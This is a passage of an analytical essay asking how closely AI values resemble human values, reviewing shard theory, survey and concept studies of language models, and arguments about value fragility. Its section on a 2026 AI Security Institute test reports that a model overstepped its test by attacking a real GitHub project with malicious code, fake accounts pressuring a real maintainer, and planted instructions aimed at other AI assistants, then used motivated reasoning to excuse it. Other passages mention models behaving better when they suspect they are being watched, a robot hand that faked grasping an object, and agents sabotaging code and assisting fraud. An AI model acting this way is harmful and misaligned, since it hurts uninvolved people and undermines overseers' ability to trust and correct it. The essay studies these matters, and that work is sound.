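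Byrnes also believes that much of the variation in personality comes from differences in the strength of shared drives, and he hopes to learn more about the drives from personality research. This fits the twin studies and Tooby and Cosmides's idea of a shared mechanism with different settings. If he is right, human variation shows what happens when a drive is slightly stronger or weaker. We can learn less from it about an AI with a drive far stronger than any person's, or with no childhood and no body.

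Nothing in pretraining resembles Sympathy Reward. The network's score depends on how well it predicts the next word, whether the writer was kind or cruel. Post-training is closer to Approval Reward, since answers that people like get higher scores. Developers can also instruct raters to favour kindness, but raters can score only the kindness they see.

Byrnes thinks today's language models are basically fine, mostly because they imitate people. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that a superintelligence would differ systematically from them, even if it came out of research on language models. He expects later systems to learn without imitating people at all. He also expects reinforcement learning to increasingly outweigh imitation if developers keep the present method. A commenter pointed out that optimists would expect a system built on human imitation to keep humanlike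 goals as it became more capable. The success of current models supports the optimists only if imitation remains a large part of training, which Byrnes doubts.

### How small rewards could grow into values

In 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory, the idea that people learn most of their values from simple rewards. They argued that the genome can't wire the concept of death directly to fear, because it doesn't contain information about where in the brain that concept will form. The problem is like trying to find where a trained network stores its concept of a tree, which is hard to do by scanning the network. But the genome can specify crude rewards, for example for sweet tastes or smiling faces, and experience can build on them.

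*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a friend smiling at you. The smile activates your brain's reward centre. Your brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke, so you are more likely to think them in similar situations. After many such events you have a shard, an influence on your decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. Shards compete over what you do. On a free evening, one may push you towards seeing your friend and another towards finishing your work.

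A value that forms this way can stop depending on the reward that created it. Suppose one button would make your dog happy but convince you that it was miserable, and another would do the reverse. Many dog owners would press the first, although the second would leave them feeling better. Turner and Pope wanted to know how a brain that learns from its own rewards comes to care about something outside itself, because developers want an AI to do the same.

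They therefore see variation between people as useful evidence. Some people care deeply about animals, which have almost no power over them, and others don't, so something in their brains or lives must explain the difference. If one sister becomes a vegan and the other a butcher, researchers can look for the experiences that led their values to differ. Pope added that an engineered version of a mechanism can work better than any natural example. Aircraft rely on the same aerodynamic principles as birds but can lift hundreds of tons, while no bird can lift even one.

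Critics have questioned whether shard theory describes people accurately. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, argues that it resembles conditioning, the learning of associations through repeated experience, but leaves out top-down influences. For example, someone who becomes convinced that all suffering matters may change how they eat, vote and shop within a week, without a separate reward for each change. Geoffrey Miller argued that the theory neglects the heritability of values. Turner answered a similar objection by pointing out that mathematical ability is heritable too, although evolution probably never wired in mathematics. Genes may affect how well certain parts of the brain learn. This answers the objection about heritability, but not the one about top-down influences.

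If the theory is even roughly right, post-training resembles the way people acquire values, because it also strengthens whatever led to a reward. This worried one reader, because training by human approval can reward deception. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Turner replied that if people learn their values by a similar process, anyone who argues that the process can't work for AI must explain why it works for people.

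The most likely explanation is that the rewards differ. Children get many rewards from things that are hard to fake for long, such as a parent's touch or a playmate who comes back the next day. The simulated hand got its reward from an observer who saw only one camera angle. The same way of learning can produce friendship when rewards are hard to fake and trickery when they are easy to fake. Under shard theory, choosing the rewards is therefore the central problem for developers, and the theory doesn't solve it.

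### A common culture

Culture can lead people within a society to share values while making societies differ from one another. National values moved apart within forty years, much too fast for inborn drives to have changed, so those drives leave much of what people value for culture to determine.

Yudkowsky and Soares think some of our best values depended on accidents of history. They credit the decline of slavery partly to Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and that they have equal status in heaven. This belief also led Christians to send missionaries abroad, which helped the religion spread. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to think that people would have turned against slavery anyway, but they doubt it. The idea of equal concern seems less accidental than they suggest, since the Stoics in Greece and the followers of Mozi in China reached versions of it before Christianity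 existed. But neither school ended slavery, so Yudkowsky and Soares may still be right that its decline depended on historical accident.

They conclude that nobody can make an AI good just by raising it like a child. Human culture had its effects because of how it interacted with human brains, and another species would have reacted differently to each event. This is a good argument against expecting a new kind of mind to repeat our moral history. It is weaker against pretraining, because a language model learns from the record of that history without having to repeat it. The record includes the sermons and pamphlets that persuaded people to oppose slavery.

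Pretraining exposes a network to far more culture than any child encounters, but it doesn't make the network a member of a culture. A child grows up mostly among people who share certain norms and who object when the child breaks them. The network has to predict a slaveholder's letters as accurately as an abolitionist's, and agreeing with the abolitionist doesn't improve its score. Post-training favours some of these views over others, so the developers and raters take the role of the child's community. The AI may then share the values they reward, which are not necessarily the values of everyone it affects.

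### Living among people who can punish you

Other writers think the main cause is the balance of power. People depend on one another to survive, and almost nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else's anger. We treat animals, which can't retaliate, much worse than we treat each other. In a discussion of Turner and Pope's ideas, one commenter doubted that anyone would turn out well if they had held total power all their life and could end any conflict by destroying the other side.

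Economic games give a rough idea of how much the threat of punishment matters. People give away much less in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game, where the other player can punish a low offer. They give even less in the dictator game when not even the experimenter can tell who gave what. Much of people's generosity therefore depends on what others can see or do, but some remains when givers are anonymous and can't be punished, and how much remains varies a great deal between individuals.

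Byrnes argued both sides of this. On the pessimistic side, he noted that he pictures being caught when he is tempted to lie, but that a superintelligence could find lies that had no chance of discovery, so nothing would hold it back. On the optimistic side, he said that he would be ashamed to be caught even in a lie the other person wouldn't mind, and that he readily contradicts people who will think less of him for it. So he seems to be protecting his pride in being honest more than his reputation. He concluded that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that they don't arise automatically.

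Observers can't easily tell such pride from fear of getting caught. Suppose a clerk could steal £1,000, and being caught would cost him £20,000. If he cares only about money, he will steal when the chance of being caught is below about 5 per cent. An honest clerk won't steal at any odds. If the employer catches one theft in ten, neither clerk will steal during his entire career unless the first finds a safe enough way to do it.

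Developers face the same difficulty when they penalise bad answers in post-training. In one way they are in a stronger position than any employer or parent, because they decide what the AI gets rewarded for, and one defender of shard theory argued that this gives people an enormous advantage. But they can penalise only what they detect, and an AI that is honest whenever detection is likely may score as well as one that is always honest. People judging other people's character also have an advantage that developers may not have, because they have always been about as clever as the people they judge. One commenter on shard theory suggested that this is why even intelligent people without a conscience tend to give themselves away. Faking good character gets easier for an AI as it becomes more capable than its judges.

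The comparison with society is even weaker after training. People still live among others who can shame, fire or imprison them. Developers can monitor an AI and retrain or withdraw it, which has a similar effect while they remain in control. An AI that no longer needed people, and that they could no longer switch off, would no longer face the pressures that keep many people decent. Its conduct would then depend on whether training had given it motives like the honest clerk's.

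### Painting the target around the bullet hole

In 2022 a LessWrong user asked whether the existence of shared human values implies that alignment is easy. The user would trust most people not to press a button that killed everyone else, even for a large personal benefit, and reasoned that if evolution and culture had produced this concern for others, perhaps AI developers could too. A commenter asked why the user had treated caring about each other as the goal of evolution and culture. The commenter argued that people admire this result because they already value it, so the user had chosen the goal to match the outcome.

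The reply is right that evolution's success at producing kindness is no evidence that developers can produce whatever values they choose, because nobody specified kindness in advance. But humans with very different upbringings mostly end up caring about their children and friends. Whatever process does this is reliable, whether or not evolution had a goal, and Turner and Pope want to find out how it works.

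Some human values were probably predictable too. Genes that make parents care for their children spread because the children carry copies of them. A participant in a later discussion argued that an anthropologist 100,000 years ago who understood our innate rewards would have predicted love of children, empathy for one's own group and revenge. The example is imaginary, and it's easier to predict values we already know about. It's also only partly reassuring, since the list includes revenge and leaves out concern for strangers.

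Eight billion people are a very large sample of human upbringings, but they all share one basic design, with minor variations. Their agreement shows that this design produces certain values under many conditions, but not what a different design would produce. Human similarity would be better evidence about AI if unrelated kinds of mind had arrived at the same values, and even wide differences between human cultures can't substitute for evidence from unrelated minds.

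Even agreement among most people may not be enough. The user who asked the question guessed that 50 to 95 per cent of people would refuse to press the button, so 5 to 50 per cent might press it. If each of 20 independently developed AIs had a 5 per cent chance of pressing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the 20 were exact copies facing the same choice, they would probably all press it or all refuse, and the chance would stay near 5 per cent.

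### Variation as a warning to engineers

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different lesson from human diversity by imagining natural selection as an engineer who wants to create a species that reliably pursues a particular outcome. The wide range of human values would be a bad sign for this engineer, because engineering requires repeatable results. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some of the variation would disappear if people knew more. For example, legislators with very different political outlooks agreed to act once it became clear that leaded petrol damaged children's brains. But the two writers doubt that knowledge would resolve every disagreement. They also reject the argument that alignment is meaningless because humans have different goals.

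The best answer is that developers control far more than natural selection or parents do. They choose the training data and the rewards, can test a model before releasing it, and can then make perfect copies of it. They also don't need every feature to be the same each time, just as a bridge builder can tolerate variation in the colour of the paint but not in the strength of the cables. How much people differ over tradition or hedonism is therefore weak evidence of how reliably training could produce an AI that refuses to kill.

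Yet the warning applies to concern for others, the feature that matters most, which varies widely between people and which psychopaths largely lack. Identical twins are the closest human equivalent to two AIs trained by the same recipe, and they still differ in their values, even if random error accounts for some of the measured difference. Turner and Pope could reply that such cases are where to look for the causes. But an engineer would need to find those causes and learn to control them before relying on the process. Copying a model perfectly also copies any flaw that the tests missed.

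## Where current AI systems fall relative to human variation

Developers have already trained many AI systems on human writing, so researchers can check Pope's prediction that human data will yield humanlike minds. They need to check separately whether a model represents the world as people do, whether it states the values that people state, and whether it acts on those values. A person can be normal in the first two respects but not the third. For example, a swindler may know exactly how a widow will feel about losing her savings and tell anyone who asks that robbing widows is wrong, but still rob her.

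Studies of representation and stated values compare models with people, so they are mainly relevant to narrowness by comparison. Studies of conduct are relevant to narrowness in consequence because they examine how a model's actions affect people.

### Sorting objects

In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, which takes only text, and Gemini Pro Vision, which also takes pictures, to pick the odd one out of three objects. If the objects are a lamb, a goat and a spoon, nearly everyone picks the spoon. The researchers collected 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects and used them to calculate 66 numbers for each object, chosen so that objects the models tended to keep together had similar numbers. Many of the numbers had an obvious meaning, such as how much the object resembles an animal or a food, and the objects formed groups much like those that people's judgements produce. The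 numbers also matched patterns of activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

Training on text alone seems to be enough for language models to form many human-like concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examined the internal patterns that form when a language model infers a concept from its context. These patterns predicted human judgements and aligned closely with brain activity. The earlier *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found limits to learning from text when it compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 4,442 words. Both models were close to people on aspects of meaning such as emotion, but less close on sensation and movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with its training on images.

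In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis to explain such agreement. It holds that as networks improve, they converge on the same representation of the world, even if one learns from photographs and another from text, because the world behind the data is the same. The researchers took pictures with captions and found each picture's nearest neighbours inside an image network and each caption's nearest neighbours inside a language network. They then counted how many neighbours the two had in common. Better language models matched the image networks more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1.

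Later tests have given mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the internal codes of different text networks without matched examples, which would be very hard if the codes did not have similar shapes. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that some measures of similarity rise simply because networks get bigger. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent overall convergence disappeared, although image and text networks still tended to place the same items close together.

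If the hypothesis is right, agreement about objects is poor evidence of shared values. Networks would agree with people because both have learned about the same objects. An AI that had never processed a human sentence might come to represent those objects in a similar way, but it would not learn from them what to want. The two sisters in the earlier example, the vegan and the butcher, would both pick the spoon but still disagree about what to do with the lamb.

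### Predicting what people choose

Another approach is to train a model directly on human behaviour. For a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Marcel Binz and colleagues further trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. The new model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people whose data it had not seen, and beat psychologists' specialised models in almost every experiment. It still did well when the researchers changed the story around a task. Its internal patterns also predicted brain scans better than Llama's did, although it had not been trained on scans.

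Other psychologists doubted that Centaur works like a human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits, where people usually manage about seven, and that it could produce a reaction time of one millisecond, which no human could match. Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed the instructions so that a person would answer differently, for example by telling Centaur to always choose the same option. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made in the original experiment.

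The critics tested Centaur in situations unlike those it was trained on, which is where Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect a strange intelligence to stop resembling a familiar one. But even if Centaur predicted human behavior perfectly, we would learn little from it about an AI's values. Its training rewarded it equally for predicting that a generous player would share the money and that a selfish one would keep it, so the training didn't favor either behavior.

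### The nearest country

Researchers usually measure a model's stated values by giving it a questionnaire designed for people. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) was among the first studies to compare a model with national cultures, using large cross-cultural surveys and psychological tests. The answers of OpenAI's GPT models of the time were an outlier among the human ones. On tests of thinking, the models most resembled people in WEIRD societies, and the resemblance fell steeply with a population's cultural distance from those societies, with a correlation of −0.70.

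These two findings are compatible, since a model's answers can differ from those of every human group and still be closer to one group's than to any other's. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give that closeness. In 2024 Julien Boelaert and colleagues argued that language models have their own response patterns, which match no human group.

A model's stated values can also be close to one society's and unacceptable to another. In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia used the World Values Survey to compare the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen with those of WEIRD countries. BLOOM's and Qwen's answers were less WEIRD and more culturally varied than the other models', but slightly more likely to conflict with human rights, especially those of women. A developer who wants a model to represent more of humanity therefore has to decide which human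 values to leave out.

Researchers can also ask models to answer as citizens of different countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) did this with ten models and 20 countries, and scored the answers on six dimensions of culture. The real countries were spread out, but the models' versions bunched together near the middle of almost every dimension. As noted earlier, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is was 1.6 in Pakistan and 6.7 in the Netherlands. A model that answered 4 for both countries would be well inside the human range but badly wrong about each country.

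### How the question changes the answer

A model's place on such a map can also move when only the form of the question changes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. In some versions they reversed the order of the options, and in others they asked for an option's number instead of its words. These trivial changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation of the differences between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

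This undermines any claim that one of these models has the values of, say, Canadians. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the models fall somewhere inside the human range, because differences between countries are small compared with differences between people in the same country. A shift can be larger than the usual gap between two countries and still be small compared with the gap between two people in one of them. Khan and colleagues also did not give the altered questionnaires to people, whose answers also depend on wording and layout.

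They then told the models to answer as people from particular countries would. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between a model's answers and a country's was about six times the average distance between two countries. Software that searched for a better prompt reduced the ratio to about two. So, on average, another country's answers would have been a better guide to what Nigerians think than the answers of one of these models. Erratic answers might explain some of the bunching in the middle, because errors in opposite directions cancel out when researchers average many questions into one score.

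Khan and colleagues also looked for values the models might reveal without being asked about them. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the five models to choose between the letters. The choices changed when a model had to give its reasons first, and when it was given the role of career coach instead of hiring manager. So this less direct test did not produce a stable set of values either.

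### A price for each life

Other researchers have found that models' preferences are largely consistent. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, made models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. It tested whether the choices fitted a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that the model prefers the outcome with the higher number. Choices fit only if they are consistent, so a model that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The choices of more capable models fitted better. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued American lives less than Chinese ones, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones.

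Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o and 11 countries. When they gave the model four options, each favouring one side, they too found that it favoured some nationalities. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

People do something similar, as Bigman and Gray found when they added a neutral option to the Moral Machine's dilemmas. A preference that appears only in forced choices could still matter, for example if a hospital asked a model which of two patients should get the last ventilator. But forced choices alone don't show that the preference is a deep conviction, and neither study tested what GPT-4o would do in a hospital.

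The two papers disagree more about what to call the data than about the data themselves. A model can answer consistently in one question format and change its answers in another. Its preferences would count as values in the sense that worries people about AI if they controlled its behavior whatever the format. Questionnaires can't show that, however consistent the answers are. The models in both studies are several generations old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

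### Close to the average, and unlike almost everyone

A model can give only typical answers and still cover very little of human mind space. Suppose people rate the importance of tradition from 0 to 10, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A model answers the same question many times and always gives a rating between 4.6 and 5.4. All its answers are typical, but only 16 per cent of people would answer in that range.

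Now suppose the questionnaire has more questions, the model stays equally close to the average on each, and people's answers to different questions are unrelated:

| Number of questions | People as close to the average as the model on all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million |

If people's answers to ten questions were unrelated, the model would be more average than all but about 80 people on Earth. Real answers are partly related, so the true numbers would be less extreme, but almost nobody is average in every way. The model would look humanlike in a comparison of average answers but very unlike a human population in a comparison of how widely answers vary.

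Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, measured the spread directly in ten open models. One task came from an experiment in which people saw a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and picked the one of 88 colours they most associated with it. Each person did this twice for every word. Someone who picks grey the first time and blue the second is unsure. But if one person picks grey both times and another picks brown both times, the two have different associations. By comparing the variation within each person's answers to the variation between people, the researchers could tell whether a population contained people with different concepts or only people who answered at random.

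Researchers tried to simulate a population of individuals with each model by giving it descriptions of different people to imitate, raising the randomness of its output, or putting irrelevant, shuffled text before the question. The irrelevant text increased diversity more than the descriptions did. In the colour task, no model came near the human score of 15.82 for differences between individuals. In a second task, the models judged which animals or American politicians were most alike, and only a few models without alignment training reached the human level of individual differences.

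Murthy and colleagues found that models post-trained to match human or AI preferences were generally less diverse than versions without that training. Exceptions included Google's Gemma models when the researchers varied the randomness. They concluded that developers may be trading diversity for alignment, though their tests concerned colours and similarity rather than values.

Different developers' models also resemble one another. For "Artificial Hivemind" (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and studied more than 70 models. In one test, 25 models each wrote a metaphor about time 50 times. Nearly all the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Twenty-five people would probably have produced more than two ideas.

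In the earlier example, each of 20 AIs might press a button that kills everyone. If the resemblance extends to values, models from rival companies that learned from much the same data would fall somewhere between independent AIs and exact copies. A disaster would be less likely than with 20 independent AIs, but if one AI pressed the button, the others would be more likely to do the same and less likely to stop it.

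### Why training narrows the range

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, attribute the lack of variety in model output to several stages of training. The data contain more writing from English-speaking and well-off people than from others. Learning to predict text then favours common patterns over rare ones, and reinforcement learning from people's ratings reduces variety further. Telling a model to imitate a certain kind of person does not reliably restore that variety. In one example, a model asked for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration began by mentioning that it might not be able to see the border.

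Developers want some of this narrowing, since they use post-training partly to make threats and abuse rare. An ideal model might vary as much as people do in its metaphors but hardly at all in its willingness to kill. The findings on colours and metaphors suggest that current methods don't separate harmless variation from harmful variation very well, so they reduce both.

The people that models are compared with may also be changing. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which people's posts, essays and articles became more alike after a language model polished them, and the writers' politics, personality, age and sex became harder to guess from the text. If people increasingly write, and perhaps think, like models, future studies could find the two more similar even if the models have not become more humanlike.

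### The attack on a real software project

The clearest evidence about conduct comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected information from a simulated computer network. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model's first attempts failed and that it then turned to a real project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

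Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that others rely on. It submitted the code to a software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. It also planted instructions to try to trick other AI coding assistants. The attack failed, and AISI (2026) reported no real-world harm.

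Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then investigated whether the model had simply been mistaken about the maintainer. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary so that it doesn't run out of room. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real, that the model was on the real internet, or both. They let Mythos 5 continue the task from each edited summary, with software faking the responses of the outside world. Starting from the same summaries, they separately asked it whether an attack would be allowed and whether it would harm anyone.

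After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test, but it kept attacking at the same rate. Even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every observed run. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same gap between answers and conduct. They frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that doing so would harm real people. Of the seven models, only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did not do this. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

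So knowing what people consider harmful does not ensure that a model will avoid it. The finding also limits what we can learn from the surveys, because a questionnaire tests a model in the same way as the AISI researchers' direct questions, which Mythos 5 usually answered correctly once it had enough information. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over well to answering questions and less well to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the training details needed to check this.

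### Convenient conclusions

Developers can often inspect a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a task. Models considered the possible harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. When Mythos 5 did consider whether its target was real, it often relied on bad arguments. For example, it often inferred that the project's maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses an assistant would have such a file too.

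The researchers asked each model whether the maintainer was real and counted how often it used any of 15 types of clearly invalid argument. Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model. All of the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Carelessness alone should have produced some errors that supported the opposite conclusion. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them either. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

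This habit is familiar in people, and it resembles the self-deception that Dai saw in politics. An embezzler, for example, may tell himself that he is only borrowing the money. Mythos 5 knew the rule, endorsed it when asked and found an excuse to break it, as many people have done. In that respect its conduct was within the human range. That did not help the maintainer, but it makes it hard to use the incident as evidence that AI minds lie far from human ones.

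### The same conduct for different reasons

AISI also tested whether such attacks happen outside this one incident. The researchers created 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, and started every model with a summary of failed attempts. They recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. When a model held back, they looked in its chain of thought for the main reason:

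| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not allowed or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not allowed or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Not allowed or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Not allowed or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not allowed or harmful |
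| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, but their reasons differed as much as those of the two clerks who might steal £1,000. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or against the rules, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be hard to carry out. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's motives might therefore go ahead. OpenAI's more capable successors to GPT-5.5 did attack more often, and Mythos 5 attacked more often than the weaker Opus 4.8.

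Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2 per cent of its runs, and even when the researchers asked about the purpose of the exercise, it recognised an alignment test only 45 per cent of the time. It is therefore unclear whether the newer models have better values or behave better because they suspect that somebody is watching. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89 per cent of its runs, it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it may have concluded that there was no real victim.

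Anthropic ran its own replays of the original incident. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of them, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Anthropic also pointed out that the safeguards on its generally released models were switched off for AISI's test. Those safeguards might have blocked an attack but would not have changed what the model attempted.

A hacking challenge rewards breaking into systems, and the AISI researchers do not claim that their results apply to other kinds of work. There is some evidence of misconduct in other work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which frontier models working as autonomous agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data. These case studies show that such conduct can occur, but they do not measure how common it is.

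Nobody has given people and models the same long, frustrating task with the same opportunity to hurt a stranger. Researchers can therefore say where a model falls among people in how it sorts objects or answers a survey, but not in how it behaves under pressure. Some hackers would surely have attacked the project and many would not have, but nobody has measured how many, so there is no human rate to compare with the 60 per cent.

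## How close an AI's values need to be

Even if researchers could measure how far an AI's values were from any person's, they would still need to know what distance is safe. Yudkowsky thinks almost no distance is safe once an AI is powerful enough. If he is right, then either people given that much power would produce similar outcomes despite their different values, or people would have to fear one another's power nearly as much as an AI's.

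### Losing a single value

In January 2009 Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it derive reliably and in detail from human morality. Each of his examples leaves out one human value and keeps the rest. An AI that lacked only boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. An AI that cared about everything except conscious experience might keep making discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though he was not sure such a mind could exist.

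An intelligent mind need not get bored. Trying new things is useful, but Yudkowsky argued that it is useful only up to a point. If a man moves to a new town and cares only about eating well, he should try a number of restaurants and then go to the best one every night. Most people would still want a change, because evolution gave them a taste for novelty itself, which an AI need not have.

Yudkowsky did not think that every omission would be fatal. Carlsmith, citing the researcher Katja Grace, notes that the examples are a rather special kind of small difference. Removing boredom affects only one value, but it removes it completely. An AI that got bored a little less easily than we do would be a much closer match, and the examples don't show that the future it created would be worthless. Elsewhere, though, Yudkowsky has suggested that even small random changes to an exact definition of happiness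 would quickly destroy most of what made it worthwhile.

Carlsmith thinks the closest thing to a formal argument that an AI's values must match ours very closely is extremal Goodhart, a version of the rule that a measure becomes a worse guide once people aim at it. An AI's values and ours may rank familiar options in much the same order, but a superintelligence would search a vastly larger range of options, where that agreement may break down. If it does, the best option by the AI's values would be no better by ours than one picked at random, and almost every random arrangement of matter is worthless to us. Carlsmith adds that defenders of the argument need to say much more about when and why the agreement breaks down.

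### The same argument about people

Extremal Goodhart isn't specific to machines, so Carlsmith applied it to people in 2024. He borrowed Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, the lines all follow the same route, so it doesn't matter which one you take. After that they separate, and their last stops are on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, most moral theories approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor, but following them to the end would lead to very different places.

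Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two may donate to the same charities, but with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might eliminate all life to prevent suffering. Even two classical utilitarians who define pleasure slightly differently might each consider the other's ideal universe a waste.

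Carlsmith pointed out that people change a little when they read a book or fall in love, so someone who took the argument literally could not trust even their own future self with the universe. He was only showing what follows from a set of assumptions, which include that some agent will gain complete control and that slightly wrong values are disastrous. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to weaken at least one of these assumptions, which may also weaken the case against AI.

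### When a near match is good enough

Whether slightly different values are disastrous depends on how they differ. Suppose Ann and Ben each score a million possible futures. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Ann's favourite future will score about 4.86 for her and, on average, about 4.38 (0.9 × 4.86) for Ben. Ben's own favourite would score about 4.86 for him, so he loses only a tenth, and only about six of the million futures would score higher than 4.38 for him. He would lose the same proportion if Ann had more futures to choose from. With a trillion, her favourite would score about 7.1 for her and about 6.4 for him.

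That result assumes that the correlation holds for extreme futures as well as ordinary ones. Now suppose that one future in a thousand is strange, because it involves something outside all human experience, such as redesigning everyone's brain. Ann's and Ben's scores for strange futures are unrelated, and they vary three times as widely as the others. The correlation across all million futures is still 0.89, but Ann's favourite will almost certainly be a strange one:

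| Futures Ann chooses from | Ann's score | Ben's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10, all ordinary | 1.54 | 1.38 |
| 1,000,000, all ordinary | 4.86 | 4.38 |
| 1,000,000, of which 1,000 are strange | 9.7 | 0 |

This is a simple example of extremal Goodhart. If Ann and Ben only chose from ten futures at a time, 99 per cent of their choices would include no strange futures, so their everyday agreement would give little warning of what Ann would do with more power.

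How people combine their values also matters. Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide between health, freedom, friendship and beauty. Ben judges a future by multiplying the four amounts together, so a future that lacks any one of them is worthless to him. His ideal is 25 units of each. Ann ignores beauty and splits the units equally between the other three, which makes the future worthless to Ben.

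But suppose Ben instead adds up the square roots of the four amounts, so that each extra unit of a good matters less than the one before and no single good is essential. Ann's choice would then give him 87 per cent of the value of his ideal. The table shows what he would get if she set aside something for beauty and split the rest equally:

| Units for beauty | Ben's value if he multiplies | Ben's value if he adds square roots |
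|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 69% | 98% |
| 5 | 41% | 96% |
| 1 | 9% | 91% |
| 0 | 0% | 87% |

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* treats the value of the future as a product of many factors. A future that scores 100 per cent on nine factors and 10 per cent on the tenth has an average score of 91 per cent, but its value is only 10 per cent of the maximum. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* calls a moral view easygoing if, on that view, a wide range of futures are close to the best achievable one, and fussy otherwise. Forethought concludes that most plausible views are fussy.

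This is a high standard, because it compares each future with the best one possible. A future that reached only 10 per cent of that value might still be far better than the present. People also seem to combine values in both ways. They'll give up some time with friends for a better-paid job, which fits adding, but few would give up consciousness for any amount of anything else, which fits multiplying. So an AI with slightly different priorities may do little harm, but one that gives no weight to something essential could make the future worthless.

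### Decency without a shared ideal

People rarely have to live in someone else's ideal universe. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that its conclusions about extremes have little bearing on normal life, where nearly everyone wants to keep the oxygen in the atmosphere and most people care about others for their own sake. Alice's everyday actions don't tend to make Bob worse off, even if he would hate the universe she would create. The commenter was much more worried about the roughly 1 per cent of people who are honest only when it benefits them, and dreaded a world where 90 per cent were like that.

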